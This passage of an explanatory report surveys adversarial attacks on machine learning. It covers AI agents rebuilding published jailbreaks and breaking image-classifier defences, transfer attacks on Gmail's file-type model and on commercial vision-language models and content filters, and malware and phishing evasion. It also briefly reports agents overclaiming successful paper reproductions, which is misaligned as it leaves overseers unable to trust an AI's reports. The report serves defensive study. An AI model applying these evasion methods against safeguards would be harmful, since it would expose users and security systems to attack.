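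Web pages and network traffic have similar limits. A phishing page can have 12 links or 13, but not 12.05, and adding a link also increases the page's length, which may be another feature. A network packet contains its length and a checksum, a number calculated from the contents to detect errors. If an attack changes one part of the packet without updating the parts that depend on it, the receiving computer will probably discard the packet before it can do any harm.

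According to Demetrio and colleagues, one misplaced byte in a program will most likely break the whole file. They therefore replace x + δ in the earlier formula with h(x; δ), where h is a set of changes known to be safe for that type of file, and δ controls which changes the attack makes and how large they are. The attack then searches only among files that still work. They also measure the size of a change differently. For Windows programs, they count the bytes the attack inserts, deletes or replaces, because the usual measures for images have little meaning there.

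The safe changes differ by application. Spammers can add words that are common in legitimate email, or misspell words that are typical of spam. For Android malware, published attacks add permissions and function calls that the program doesn't need. For Windows malware, many changes add content to parts of the file that have no effect when the program runs. Most of these changes add something because adding is usually safer than removing.

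Some attacks test whether the altered malware still works instead of relying only on safe changes. Demetrio and colleagues describe one in which a learning program tries sequences of changes and gets a reward when a file evades the detector. The changes can break the malware, so every attempt has to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing suspicious files. The attack also needs thousands of queries to the detector, which a commercial product might block.

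Demetrio and colleagues put most of the safe changes and search methods for Windows malware into SecML Malware, the library in the table above, and added a command-line tool for running them. The code already accounts for the rules of the Windows file format, which an attacker starting from an image attack in Foolbox would have to work out first.

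## How AI agents shorten the step from paper to code

Much of the work of turning a paper into a running attack is ordinary programming, and AI agents can now do a good deal of it. These agents are language models that can read files, write code, run it and respond to errors. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, February 2026, revised July 2026) measured how long agents take to rebuild published jailbreaks.

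The agents rebuilt 30 attacks from 26 papers dated October 2023 to December 2025. They could consult the paper's own code for 22 of the attacks and had only the paper's text for the other 8. Rebuilding an attack took 28.2 minutes on average (median 25.0, range 3 to 96). These times cover reading the paper and writing, testing and checking the code. Measuring the attack's success rate on a full set of test questions took extra time.

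According to Fang and colleagues, when engineers do this work by hand, new attacks reach the software for evaluating models weeks or months after publication. That delay includes the time before anyone starts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 28 minutes. A good programmer could probably rebuild the simplest of these attacks in an afternoon. But an agent can start on the day a paper appears, and one person can run several agents at once.

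### How accurate the rebuilt attacks are

Fang and colleagues compared each rebuilt attack's success rate with the rate in the original paper, using the same target model and settings where they could. The success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. On average, it was 0.26 percentage points higher for the rebuilt attacks than for the originals.

That average makes the copies look better than they are, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The mean absolute gap, which ignores the direction of each error, is 5.7 points. It rises to 5.9 after correcting three gaps in the paper's table that don't match the success rates beside them. Individual results range from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it, and 6 of the 30 are more than 10 points off.

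In the table, the 8 attacks that agents rebuilt from text alone fell short of the published rates by about 4.5 points on average, while the 22 with code exceeded them by about 2. The overall average hides this difference.

The procedure also pushed the average up, because it retried attacks that scored too low but not those that scored too high. When an attack scored more than 10 points below the published rate, an agent looked for the cause and tried once more, and the system kept the new version if it did at least as well as the old one.

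For a researcher, a score higher than the original's is also an error, because the new code must differ from the original in some way, though an attacker would welcome the higher score. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point excess partly to stronger retries after a failed attempt.

The team had agents rebuild five attacks with and without the original code to measure how much it helps. The rebuilt attacks had an average success rate of 66.5% when agents had only the paper's text and 86.3% when they also had the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. The gain from having the code ranged from about 5 percentage points for the simplest attacks to 49 for a complicated one. The typical gain is probably smaller, because the team chose some of the five attacks for their large gains in the main experiment.

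The agents read the authors' code without running it and learned mostly small details, such as default settings that the paper didn't mention. Papers in other fields have similar gaps. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) treats this tacit knowledge as a main obstacle to automated reproduction and tests a way to recover it, using papers on subjects such as recommendation systems.

Misreading the paper can do more damage than writing poor code. In one test, Fang and colleagues had a different model read the paper and plan the implementation, and the success rate of one complicated attack fell from 100% to 46%. When they removed the planning step, the rate fell only to 94%, presumably because the coding agent had no bad plan to follow.

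### What the 30 attacks leave out

Fang and colleagues included only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. Papers that follow a common test procedure are probably easier to reproduce than average, and their results are easier to check.

The rebuilt attacks are also short, at 101 to 1,385 lines each, with a shared library handling routine tasks such as sending requests to a model. The central logic of one attack takes 18 lines. All of the attacks work through text prompts, and the team left out white-box attacks and attacks that use images. The 28-minute figure is therefore a poor guide to how long an agent would need for a poisoning attack, which involves training a model, or for malware evasion, where the altered file still has to run.

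The comparison with published results also covers only models that the original papers tested, which in all but one case meant a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. When the team ran the same 30 attacks against GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, the average success rate was 29.5%, although one attack reached 94%. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average was 9.1%.

### Breaking defences without an attack to copy

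Carlini and colleagues set agents a harder task in AutoAdvExBench. The agent has to work out an attack that breaks each defence from the 46 papers whose code the researchers got to work. All of these defences are meant to protect image classifiers.

The agent gets the defence's source code, a working version of the defended classifier, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change each pixel. It has to return altered versions of the images. Under the main scoring rule, an attack succeeds if the classifier's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its original accuracy. A program can check this, so scoring doesn't require human judgement.

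The benchmark has 75 defences. Of these, 51 are implementations from real research projects, including several versions of some defences. The other 24 are published defences rewritten for a Google self-study course to make them easy to analyse. Comparing the two groups shows how much of the difficulty comes from messy code.

In the first results, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the research code. It broke 21% of those defences and 54% of the course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the research defences. A test using only the exercises would have ranked the older model higher, even though it did worse on real code.

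Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps, which shows where the agents failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research implementations into a form it could use and obtained gradients for 22. It then carried out the fast gradient sign method on 13 and a stronger attack with many small steps on 11. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had tried any attack. Obtaining gradients is difficult because many defences include an operation with no useful gradient, which the agent has to work around.

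Old software caused many of the failures. Sixteen of the defences used version 1 of TensorFlow, a machine learning package, and no model broke any of them. The models kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

The agents got little help from published research. Access to the paper describing a defence did not improve their results and sometimes made them worse, because they usually got stuck before the description could be useful. Other researchers had already broken some of the defences, but giving a model the paper that explained how made no significant difference. This may no longer hold, because Fang and colleagues used models from late 2025 and their agents could clearly turn a paper into working code, although the attacks were simpler.

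The scores rose quickly. In the version that Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the exercises, and a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Opus 4 broke only slightly more of the exercises than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but more than twice as many of the research defences. These scores are more than a year old, and current models would probably do better.

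It is hard to say what the results imply for commercial products. Research code is often messy and poorly documented, which makes it harder for a model to follow than well-kept production code. But research projects are smaller than production systems, which can have hundreds of thousands of lines. Carlini and colleagues conclude that research code is neither strictly harder nor strictly easier to attack than production code.

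### Reproducing machine learning papers in general

Benchmarks for reproducing ordinary machine learning papers cover a wider range of code than either of these studies. The results depend heavily on what the papers' authors have released. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, the agent had to reproduce one central result, chosen in advance, within a set tolerance. The table gives the success rate of the best agent in each group of papers.

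| What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Papers reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | Run the code | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then test it | 27% |
| Data only | Write the code from the paper | 15% |

Human researchers often fail to reproduce papers too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an earlier project that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the authors' code. The comparison is rough because the papers and the standard for success were different, but it suggests the agents were still well behind a persistent human.

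The agents' most common mistake was coding the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. They rarely ran out of computing time, and failed attempts used only 29% of their allowance on average. They also judged their own work poorly, claiming success in 128 of the 400 runs when an independent check by another language model confirmed only 73. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* addresses this problem by having agents record the evidence for each claim they reproduce.

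The four agents did not include any Claude, GPT or Gemini model, because of the cost, so the table probably understates what the best agents can do. But *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that a different set of replication tasks remained challenging even for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Recent papers were harder to replicate than older ones, possibly because the models had seen less about them in training or because recent experiments tend to need more computing power. Papers on language models were among the hardest. This makes the latest research harder for an attacker to use, although many jailbreaks need far less computing power than a typical experiment.

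Two older benchmarks cover the extremes of how much code agents start with. CORE-Bench has agents rerun code already known to work, and Salunkhe and colleagues report that recent models have effectively solved it. The much lower 41% in their own test comes from papers they did not select for having working code. In PaperBench, agents have to replicate 20 papers from scratch without the original code. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that each replication is graded on many small requirements, which a language model marks as passed or failed. An agent can therefore get a respectable score without reproducing a paper's main result.

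Partial success may be enough for an attacker. In Salunkhe and colleagues' study, the best agent reproduced 27% of the results from papers that came with code but no trained model, and got at least partway on 67%. An attack that works half as often as the original could still be worth using if each attempt is cheap.

### Which costs fall and which remain

Reading a paper, writing the code and debugging it have become cheaper. Salunkhe and colleagues spent an average of $12.21 per run, including computing time. Carlini and colleagues paid $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. The savings are greatest for short, prompt-based attacks with public code, and smaller for attacks that involve training a model or using old software.

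Low prices also make a high failure rate easier to accept. Suppose an agent has a 15% chance of rebuilding an attack from a paper without code, the best rate in the table. If an attacker tries ten such papers and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, for roughly $120. Attack papers may be easier or harder to reproduce than the papers in that study, and failures probably aren't independent, because an agent that mishandles one paper may mishandle similar ones. The attacker also has to find out which attempt worked, and the agents' own reports are unreliable.

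Agents can write code faster, but they don't make it easier to get access to the target. Fang and colleagues' attacks need only the ability to send prompts, which anyone with an account on a chat service already has. Carlini and colleagues gave their agents the defence's full code and unlimited attempts. Someone attacking a company's malware classifier or spam filter would have neither, and would still have to build a proxy model or send queries that the company might notice.

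Adapting an attack to a different target also remains difficult. Even the combination of agents failed on 63% of the research defences. This may be starting to get easier too. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with white-box access developed new attack methods that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. An attacker who can't inspect the target would need such a method to work on a proxy model and then transfer to the target.

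An attacker also needs a reason to use the code. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make misuse easier by reducing the engineering work. But a criminal who can already get past a filter by trial and error gains little from a quicker way to rebuild a research attack. The system most helps people who already have a target and a motive but lack the skill or time to write the code.

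## Whether an attack on one model works on another

Because a target's parameters are usually secret, an attacker often has to build the attack on a proxy model. The attack will work on the target if both models respond to the change in much the same way.

Suppose an attacker alters 100 files, 90 of them fool the proxy, and 45 of those also fool the target. The *transfer rate*, the share of files fooling the proxy that also fool the target, is 50%. The attack success rate on the target is 45%. Papers on transfer often report the success rate on the target, which is more useful to a defender.

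### Why attacks transfer

One explanation for why an attack on one model works on another is that both models were trained on the same data. Two companies that train malware classifiers on the same public collection of files will probably produce models that rely on the same patterns. If a piece of text is common in the harmless files, both models may treat it as a sign that a file is safe, and an attacker who adds it to malware could fool both.

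Attacks may also transfer because the two models have similar gradients. If they do, a change that pushes an input across the proxy's decision boundary, which separates inputs it labels one way from those it labels another, tends to push the input towards the target's boundary too. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on a model that identifies file types. The researchers trained a public version to be as accurate as the private one but to have different gradients. Attacks built on the public version alone then transferred less often, as the explanation predicts. An attacker who trained more models in the same way could regain much of the lost success rate.

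Products can also share components. If a company uses a public model unchanged, the attacker's copy is identical to the target. Shared data and components are probably also the main reasons separate models have similar gradients.

### The price of an imperfect proxy

The toy malware classifier shows how similar the two models have to be. Each of its 100 weights is +0.1 or −0.1. An attacker who knows their signs can change every feature by 0.05 and lower the file's score from 0.4 to −0.1, so the classifier labels it harmless.

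Now suppose the attacker has only a proxy, whose weights have the same signs as the target's on 80 features and the opposite signs on the other 20. On the target, 80 of the changes lower the score by a total of 0.4, and 20 raise it by a total of 0.1. The score falls by only 0.3, from 0.4 to 0.1, so the target still labels the file harmful. The attacker can't see this failure in offline tests, because the attack may have worked perfectly on the proxy.

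A larger change makes up for the errors. If the attacker changes each feature by 0.07, the score falls by 0.42 and the attack succeeds. In general, if the signs agree on k of the 100 features and the attacker changes each one by ε, the score falls by

0.1 · ε · (2k − 100).

| Features whose signs agree | Fall in score with a change of 0.05 | Smallest change that works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
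| 90 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 80 | 0.3 | 0.067 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 0 | None |

An attacker using the proxy that gets 80 features right needs a change about two-thirds larger than with full knowledge. If the proxy gets only 60 right, the change has to be five times as large as with full knowledge. A proxy that gets only half the features right is useless, because the changes cancel out. A larger change adds more visible noise to a photograph, but it may be impossible to make in a program or a network packet.

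The attacker can also train several proxies and move each feature in the majority direction among them. If five proxies each match the target on 80% of the features and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about roughly 94 features. A change of 0.05 then lowers the score by 0.44, which is enough. Proxies trained on the same data will share some errors, so the real gain is probably smaller.

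### Mismatched data, architecture and class balance

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a proxy is a poor match in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. They had been trying to test large technology companies' models through public interfaces and realised that they didn't know how to train a proxy, because they had no information about the companies' training data, how many examples of each category it contained, or the models' architecture. Much of the earlier research had avoided this difficulty by giving the attacker and the defender the same data.

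DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance (the proportion of training examples in each category). Each can match or differ between the proxy and the target, which gives eight cases.

The team used three image tasks: telling bikes from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected one set of pictures through Google and another through Bing, and kept 10,000 from each. They then trained three types of neural network (AlexNet, ResNet and VGG) on each set at four class balances, from equal numbers to a 20/80 split. This produced 72 models, 24 per task. They used each model as a proxy to build seven mathematical attacks, which they tested on all 24 models for its task, including the proxy itself. They also tested six simple edits, such as blurring a picture or covering part of it with a black square, for a total of 12,960 tests.

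Architecture had the clearest effect. The mathematical attacks worked much better when the proxy and target had the same architecture, and mostly failed when they didn't. The only attack in the set designed to transfer got the best results. When the target's task was to tell men from women, this attack fooled it almost every time in four of the eight cases.

The simple edits need no proxy, and they sometimes did better than the mathematical attacks. When Alecci and colleagues compared each edit with each mathematical attack, the edit did better in 79 of 336 comparisons for bikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women. The edits did best where the architectures differed. An attacker who knows little about the target may therefore gain nothing by using a mathematical attack instead of a simple edit.

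The balance of classes in the target's training data affected which mistakes an attacker could cause. When men made up only 20% of the target's training pictures, the strongest attack could reliably get a picture of a man labelled as a woman, whatever the balance of the proxy's data. Getting a picture of a woman labelled as a man was very hard. This could matter in security, where malicious examples are often the minority and attackers want them to pass as harmless.

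The paper concludes that using different data can reduce transfer, but its evidence for this is weaker. Its main test compares Bing-trained models attacking Google-trained ones with the reverse. The data differ in both cases, so the test can't show how much the mismatch itself reduces transfer. The paper also reports a statistically significant difference for cats and dogs, although it describes the two curves for that task as almost overlapping.

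The tasks were simple and the networks were already old in 2023. Each attack used a single proxy, so a well-prepared attacker might do better. Researchers still use the framework. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies it to models that detect faked media. It keeps the class balance equal, which leaves four cases.

### A malware detector in production

Nasr and colleagues studied Magika, a neural network that Google uses in Gmail to identify the types of attached files. Gmail then sends each file to a scanner for its type, such as a PDF scanner. If Magika gets the type wrong, a malicious file may go to a scanner that isn't built to recognise it.

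Google had released Magika as open-source software. The researchers, most of them at Google, suspected that Gmail used the same parameters and confirmed it by sending test files with the Gmail team's permission. So anyone who downloaded Magika had white-box access to part of a commercial security system and needed no proxy. The team adapted GCG, the published attack on chat models, to search for bytes in a file.

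Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file. In a first test on 1,130 files of 113 types, changing 5 of those bytes made it misidentify 90% of the files, but the test didn't check whether the altered files still worked. A second test covered seven common formats and changed only bytes that a file doesn't need to work. With 13 changed bytes, the attack succeeded 90% of the time in every format.

These percentages are for misidentified files, and the evidence that malware could get through Gmail as a whole is much more limited. The researchers showed this with one malicious PDF, chosen because popular antivirus programs didn't detect it. They also had to get it past Gmail's other file-type checks before it reached another account they owned.

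Gmail could defend against the attack by using a private model that differs from the public one. This would turn the white-box attack into a transfer attack, developed on the public model and used against the private one. The team tried several ways of making the two models different.

| What differs in the private model | Result with one proxy | Result with many proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices made in training | 35% success with 10 changed bytes | Close to a direct attack on the target |
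| Architecture | Lower success than with the same architecture | Better, but without certain success |
| Which parts of the file the model reads | Much lower success | Over 90% success, with up to 4,096 proxies |

On the public model itself, the figure for the same number of changed bytes was at least 90%, compared with 35% here. Retraining helped, but only against an attacker with few proxies, much as in the toy example. The team also tried adversarial training, which adds altered files to the training data with their correct labels. Training the model to resist 15 changed bytes cut its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to below 90%, far too low for an email service.

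The defence that Google adopted scrambles the file's bytes with a secret key before the model reads them. It uses only one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally applies many, because more rounds made the model less accurate. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file. Without the key, an attacker can't easily train a proxy that transforms the bytes in the same way. An attacker who trained 512 proxies with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

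But fifty bytes may not be much of an obstacle. According to Nasr and colleagues, most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 bytes that an attacker can change freely, though they accept that the number of bytes is an imperfect measure of effort. Enough changes, even random ones, can confuse the defended model. The defence is meant only to ensure that the public version gives an attacker no advantage. It doesn't stop someone who obtains the key or can send the system a great many test files.

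### Vision-language models

Attackers can't download most of the largest commercial models, but they can download models that process images in a similar way. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used versions of one such model, CLIP, as proxies to attack vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. CLIP turns pictures and text into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them. The team slightly altered photographs so that CLIP matched them to something else, then showed the altered photographs to commercial models whose internals they didn't know.

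The basic technique dates from 2016, and it worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In one test, researchers altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, including the Moon landing, and asked each model five times per photograph whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly called the events fake in 37.5% of answers, GPT-5.4 in 67.5% and Grok 4.2 in 97.5%.

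Another test used 90 pictures, made by altering photographs of ten public figures so that each person resembled each of the other nine according to CLIP. The four models that did not refuse to name people failed to give the right name for 84% to 96% of the pictures, but gave the name the attackers wanted for only 22% to 54%. Causing any mistake is much easier than causing a particular one, so a published success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two the researchers counted.

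The attack also worked on content filters. An image-generation model from Google refused every request to edit unaltered photographs of public figures, but accepted 86% of the same requests after the attack had altered the photographs.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the transfer to basic visual representations that models with different architectures share. This fits earlier findings that images designed to be misrecognised transfer consistently between models, while images designed as jailbreaks or prompt injections do so unreliably. A defender can't assume that a model vulnerable to one kind of image attack is equally vulnerable to the other.

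The attacks worked on other models more often than those in the DUMB study, where a different architecture was usually enough to stop an attack. This was despite smaller changes to the pictures. Most were at most 8/255, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the DUMB team tried values up to 0.3. The difference may be due to the method, since Zhang and colleagues used several proxies at once and repeatedly varied the picture during the attack to make the result less dependent on any one model. Developers also train CLIP and the commercial models on very broad collections of images, so these models may have more in common than small networks trained on a few thousand pictures.

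The attack works less well on pictures with prominent text, because the models can read the words. For photographs of medicine packets, the team had to make the changes four times as large. Long answers sometimes revealed the attack by naming an object that wasn't in the picture. The changes can also be visible in high-resolution images. But an attacker can try different pictures on a private account and publish only those that work, so the measured success rates may understate the risk.

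### Network intrusion detection

A network intrusion detection system checks a network's traffic for signs of an attack and alerts the administrators. Many published attacks target the machine learning models in these systems. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) argues that most of these attacks depend on access or knowledge that a real attacker wouldn't have.

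The main difficulty is that outsiders can't see the model's output. They can't build a proxy from its answers, as researchers did with an email filter from the security company Proofpoint, and they may never learn whether an attack transferred. They could train a proxy on similar traffic instead. One of the most realistic attacks in the review, a 2023 method for disguising botnet traffic, does this, but it assumes the attacker has half of the target's training data.

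Attackers also don't know which features the model uses. An image classifier takes pixels, but each intrusion detection system calculates its own features from the traffic, such as the length of a connection or the number of packets. Some features depend on how the victim's server replies, so the attacker can't set them directly. Others are linked, so an attacker can't, for example, make a connection last longer while also shortening the gaps between packets in both directions.

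These limits further increase the change an attacker with a poor proxy must make. In the toy example, suppose the attacker can change only 50 of the 100 features and the proxy is right about 40 of those. The smallest change that works is 0.133 per feature, more than three times what an attacker with full knowledge and no restrictions needs.

Retraining makes it even harder to transfer an attack, because the target changes while the attacker is preparing. elShehaby and Matrawy tested this by retraining three types of model daily with traffic data from 2018. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model on the first day and generated attacks with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

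The attacks cut the accuracy of a support vector machine from 99.8% to 15%. This is a simple model that here worked much like the toy classifier. After one retraining, attacks based on the old version had no measurable effect, and accuracy returned to 99.8%. The accuracy of two neural networks fell to between 58% and 84%, then recovered to between 93% and 99% over the next two days. The new training data contained no attack examples.

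The toy example suggests why so little retraining can be enough to make an attack fail. A change of 0.05 works only if the attacker has the right sign for at least 90 of the 100 features, so it fails if retraining reverses 11 signs. An attacker who made larger changes might get some of the effect back.

Accuracy also understates the remaining risk. One of the neural networks detected all the malicious traffic before the attack and 51% during it. A day later it detected 88%, so about one malicious connection in eight still got through. The experiment covered only three days and one dataset, and the attacker relied on a single outdated copy of the model. In the Gmail study, a single proxy also did badly against a retrained model, but many proxies did well. The intrusion detection result therefore doesn't prove that daily retraining stops a persistent attacker. Retraining also probably wouldn't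 stop random changes to traffic, which don't depend on the model's gradients, though these work inconsistently.

Models for the same task can also differ widely in how vulnerable they are. A follow-up paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), tested about 2,200 configurations of neural networks for intrusion detection. At the largest input change tested, attacks on a small network with 30 features succeeded less than 30% of the time. Attacks succeeded almost every time on some deeper networks that used all 123 features, even after adversarial training.

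These were white-box tests, so they don't measure transfer. The paper attributes part of the small network's advantage to its activation function (the rule that determines each neuron's output), which often produces a gradient of zero and so gives the attack no direction to follow. An attacker could get directions from a proxy model with a different activation function, so the advantage may be smaller against a transfer attack.

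### When the same model class is good evidence

A published attack on a model of the same class is strong evidence that a target is vulnerable if the target uses the same parameters, as Gmail did. The evidence is also fairly strong if the target is a lightly modified version of the attacked model, because a small amount of further training changes the gradients but may leave most of them similar. Many products may be lightly modified versions, since nearly half of the practitioners in the survey by Grosse and colleagues adapted a third-party model.

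If two models share no components, the best evidence that an attack on one will work on the other is that it has already worked on several independently built models. The CLIP results provide this evidence for attacks that make models misrecognise photographs. A company that deploys a new vision-language model should expect it to be vulnerable to these attacks until tests show otherwise, even if nobody has published an attack on that model.

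Sharing only a task is weak evidence that an attack on one model will work on another. A "malware classifier" can be a neural network that reads raw bytes or a set of decision trees that uses a list of program functions, and an attack on one may not apply to the other. Even if the architectures match, a result from one proxy and one target is weak evidence about a system with different features or frequent retraining. It is weaker still if the attack produced input values that no real file or packet could contain.

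A failed transfer is weak evidence of safety because the researchers may have used too few proxies or too small a change. In the Gmail study, using more proxies raised the success rate from 35% to nearly that of a direct attack. Defenders have the target's parameters, so they don't have to rely on transfer. They can run the published attack on their own model, limit it to changes that a real input could contain, and then repeat the test with proxies to see how much less effective an outsider's attack would be.

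## What attackers have been observed to use

Testing a published attack on their own model doesn't tell defenders whether criminals use it. The best-known study of what real attackers do is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, by Apruzzese and colleagues. Besides surveying conference papers, they examined attacks made on working systems in 2021 and 2022 and found mostly old, simple tricks.

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022, and found no case they could trace to adversarial examples. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The search was a weak test because journalists may not use either term when they report that criminals got past a filter.

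### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A security company then gave the team access to the records of its phishing detector. Phishing pages imitate a known brand's website to steal passwords. The detector runs several image classifiers on features such as the logo and the login form and combines their results into a confidence score. The company blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends those with uncertain scores to human analysts. In July 2022, 9,174 pages had uncertain scores.

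Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of about 4,600 of these pages to find 100 that could be adversarial examples. The pages they rejected had confused the detector because they looked unlike anything in its training data. Some showed a brand's new logo.

The 100 remaining pages used simple tricks, and many used more than one. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, and left the name out on 16. On other pages, they stretched the logo, put a pattern behind it, or misspelled words such as "password". Several of these tricks prevent software from reading text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades.

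Apruzzese and colleagues think it unlikely that the phishers computed gradients, but they wrote in their conference slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)". They couldn't rule it out because it is very hard to tell an educated guess from a calculated change by looking at the result.

The way the team selected the pages also limits the finding. If an attack made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the page never reached the analysts, so the sample contains only attacks that partly worked. The researchers then picked out candidates by eye, which favours visible changes, such as a blurred logo, over changes too small to see. The sample of 100 pages is small, too. If 3% of such pages involved gradient-based attacks, a random sample of that size would contain none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

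A crude trick that confuses a detector may also make a person suspicious. For *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that had got past a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most of the pages supplied by the detector's company were poorly made, and participants easily spotted the bad ones. But some of the better pages fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts. Phishers therefore have some reason to want changes that people can't see, even if visible ones are enough to get past the detector.

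The most extensive evidence on phishing comes from Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*. They ran seven detectors on about 451,000 phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023, and analysed 6,000 of the failures by hand. Many of the tricks were again simple. Some pages had no logo, which left logo-based detectors with nothing to compare. A fake Facebook page had the company's name in capitals and a different font. Other pages exploited detectors that work in stages, for instance by leaving out the login form that one stage looks for. Others had logos or layouts that the detectors confused with those of harmless sites.

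Ji and colleagues also tested logos they had altered, some with visible edits and others with small calculated changes to the pixels. Both methods seriously weakened the logo-based detectors, so a phisher who can change a colour or a font may gain little from calculating pixel changes. The results are better evidence of which tricks work than of what the phishers intended, because the detectors came from research papers and the phishers were probably not trying to fool those models. The capitals on the Facebook page may just be the result of careless copying.

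### What skilled contestants chose

A contest in 2021 shows how people with security skills attack a detector when they can choose their method. Contestants had to rewrite the code of ten phishing pages so that the pages looked the same in a browser but got past seven detectors. They couldn't see inside the detectors, but each query returned a phishing probability, and a result below 0.1 counted as a success. If teams tied on successes, the one that had used fewer queries ranked higher. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

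| Place | Queries | What is known about the work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | Two people using expert knowledge of web pages, finished on day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | Method not published |
| 3 | 608 | One person using expert knowledge, finished on day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, had planned to copy the detectors with a published technique and attack the copies. They gave up this plan, which would have taken many queries, when they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred. So the scoring rule discouraged the published method. A criminal whose queries are free and go unnoticed might prefer the fourth team's approach.

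The number of queries was also a poor guide to effort. The winners used about half as many queries as the third-place contestant but finished a month later. They spent part of that month waiting to see how others did, so it is unclear how much longer they worked. Both the winners and the third-place contestant knew how web pages work and needed no gradients.

### Eight supposedly real cases

Lists of real-world attacks on AI contain many demonstrations by researchers. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) examined eight cases, most from MITRE ATLAS and the rest from well-known papers on attacks presented as practical. They counted an attack as real-world only if it took place outside academia, targeted an organisation that did not want it, and was carried out with malicious intent.

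They checked each case for six problems:

1. The attacker would have an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
3. Defenders could largely prevent it with measures outside machine learning.
4. Researchers tested it only in an academic setting, without the rest of the system.
5. Academics attacked a realistic or working system, but without malice.
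6. An outsider found the weakness and reported it to the owner, so criminals may never have used it.

| Case | Problems found |
|---|---|
| Getting malware past the antivirus product Cylance | 6 |
| Copying a machine translation model | 2, 4, 5 |
| Exposed code and training data of a face recognition service | 6 |
| A printed patch on a hat that hides the wearer from face recognition | 1, 2, 4 |
| Evading Proofpoint's spam filter | 2, 6 |
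| Tax fraud in China using face recognition | 3 |
| Alleged copying of Google's search results by Microsoft's Bing | None |
| A sound that fools speaker verification | 2, 3, 4 |

The six problems differ in seriousness. The third means that the victim could have prevented the attack, but the attack was still real. The tax fraud is therefore the only case in the table that is clearly a crime. Google's accusation against Bing passes all six tests, but Microsoft denied copying the results in the way Google described, and neither company needed machine learning for what it did.

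The second problem often comes from studying a model apart from the setting where it is used. A hat with a strange printed patch may defeat face recognition, but any guard can see that the wearer is hiding. The attack on the translation model copied its translation for one pair of languages, while the commercial service covers more than 100 languages. Copying every pair would take thousands of attacks, so a competitor might as well build its own system.

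Raff and colleagues left out cases in which people did all the work by hand, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to write racist messages, so their review can't show how common manual attacks are compared with automated ones. Few of the best-known automated cases in the review involved a criminal.

### Cylance and the padded emails

Cylance's antivirus product used a machine learning detector, along with a list of known harmless software to prevent false alarms. In 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini extracted the list by reverse-engineering the product. When they added text associated with the harmless software to malicious files, the detector labelled the files harmless.

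According to Raff and colleagues, this was a rediscovery of the "good word" attack on spam filters, which Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published in 2005. Suppose a spam filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights and blocks any message that scores above zero. If a spam message scores 3 and each common, innocent word lowers the score by 0.2, adding 16 such words brings the score to −0.2, and the message gets through.

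The fast gradient sign method works in a similar way, but the attacker has to calculate which direction to change each input value. A spammer can guess that adding ordinary words will make a message look legitimate, but Ashkenazy and Zini had to reverse-engineer the antivirus product to find the right text. They could do this because antivirus companies sell to home users, so anyone can get a copy.

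The published research might have helped Cylance more than it would have helped an attacker. Papers on defending against good-word attacks go back to at least 2008, and a developer who knew them might have expected the same trick to work on files.

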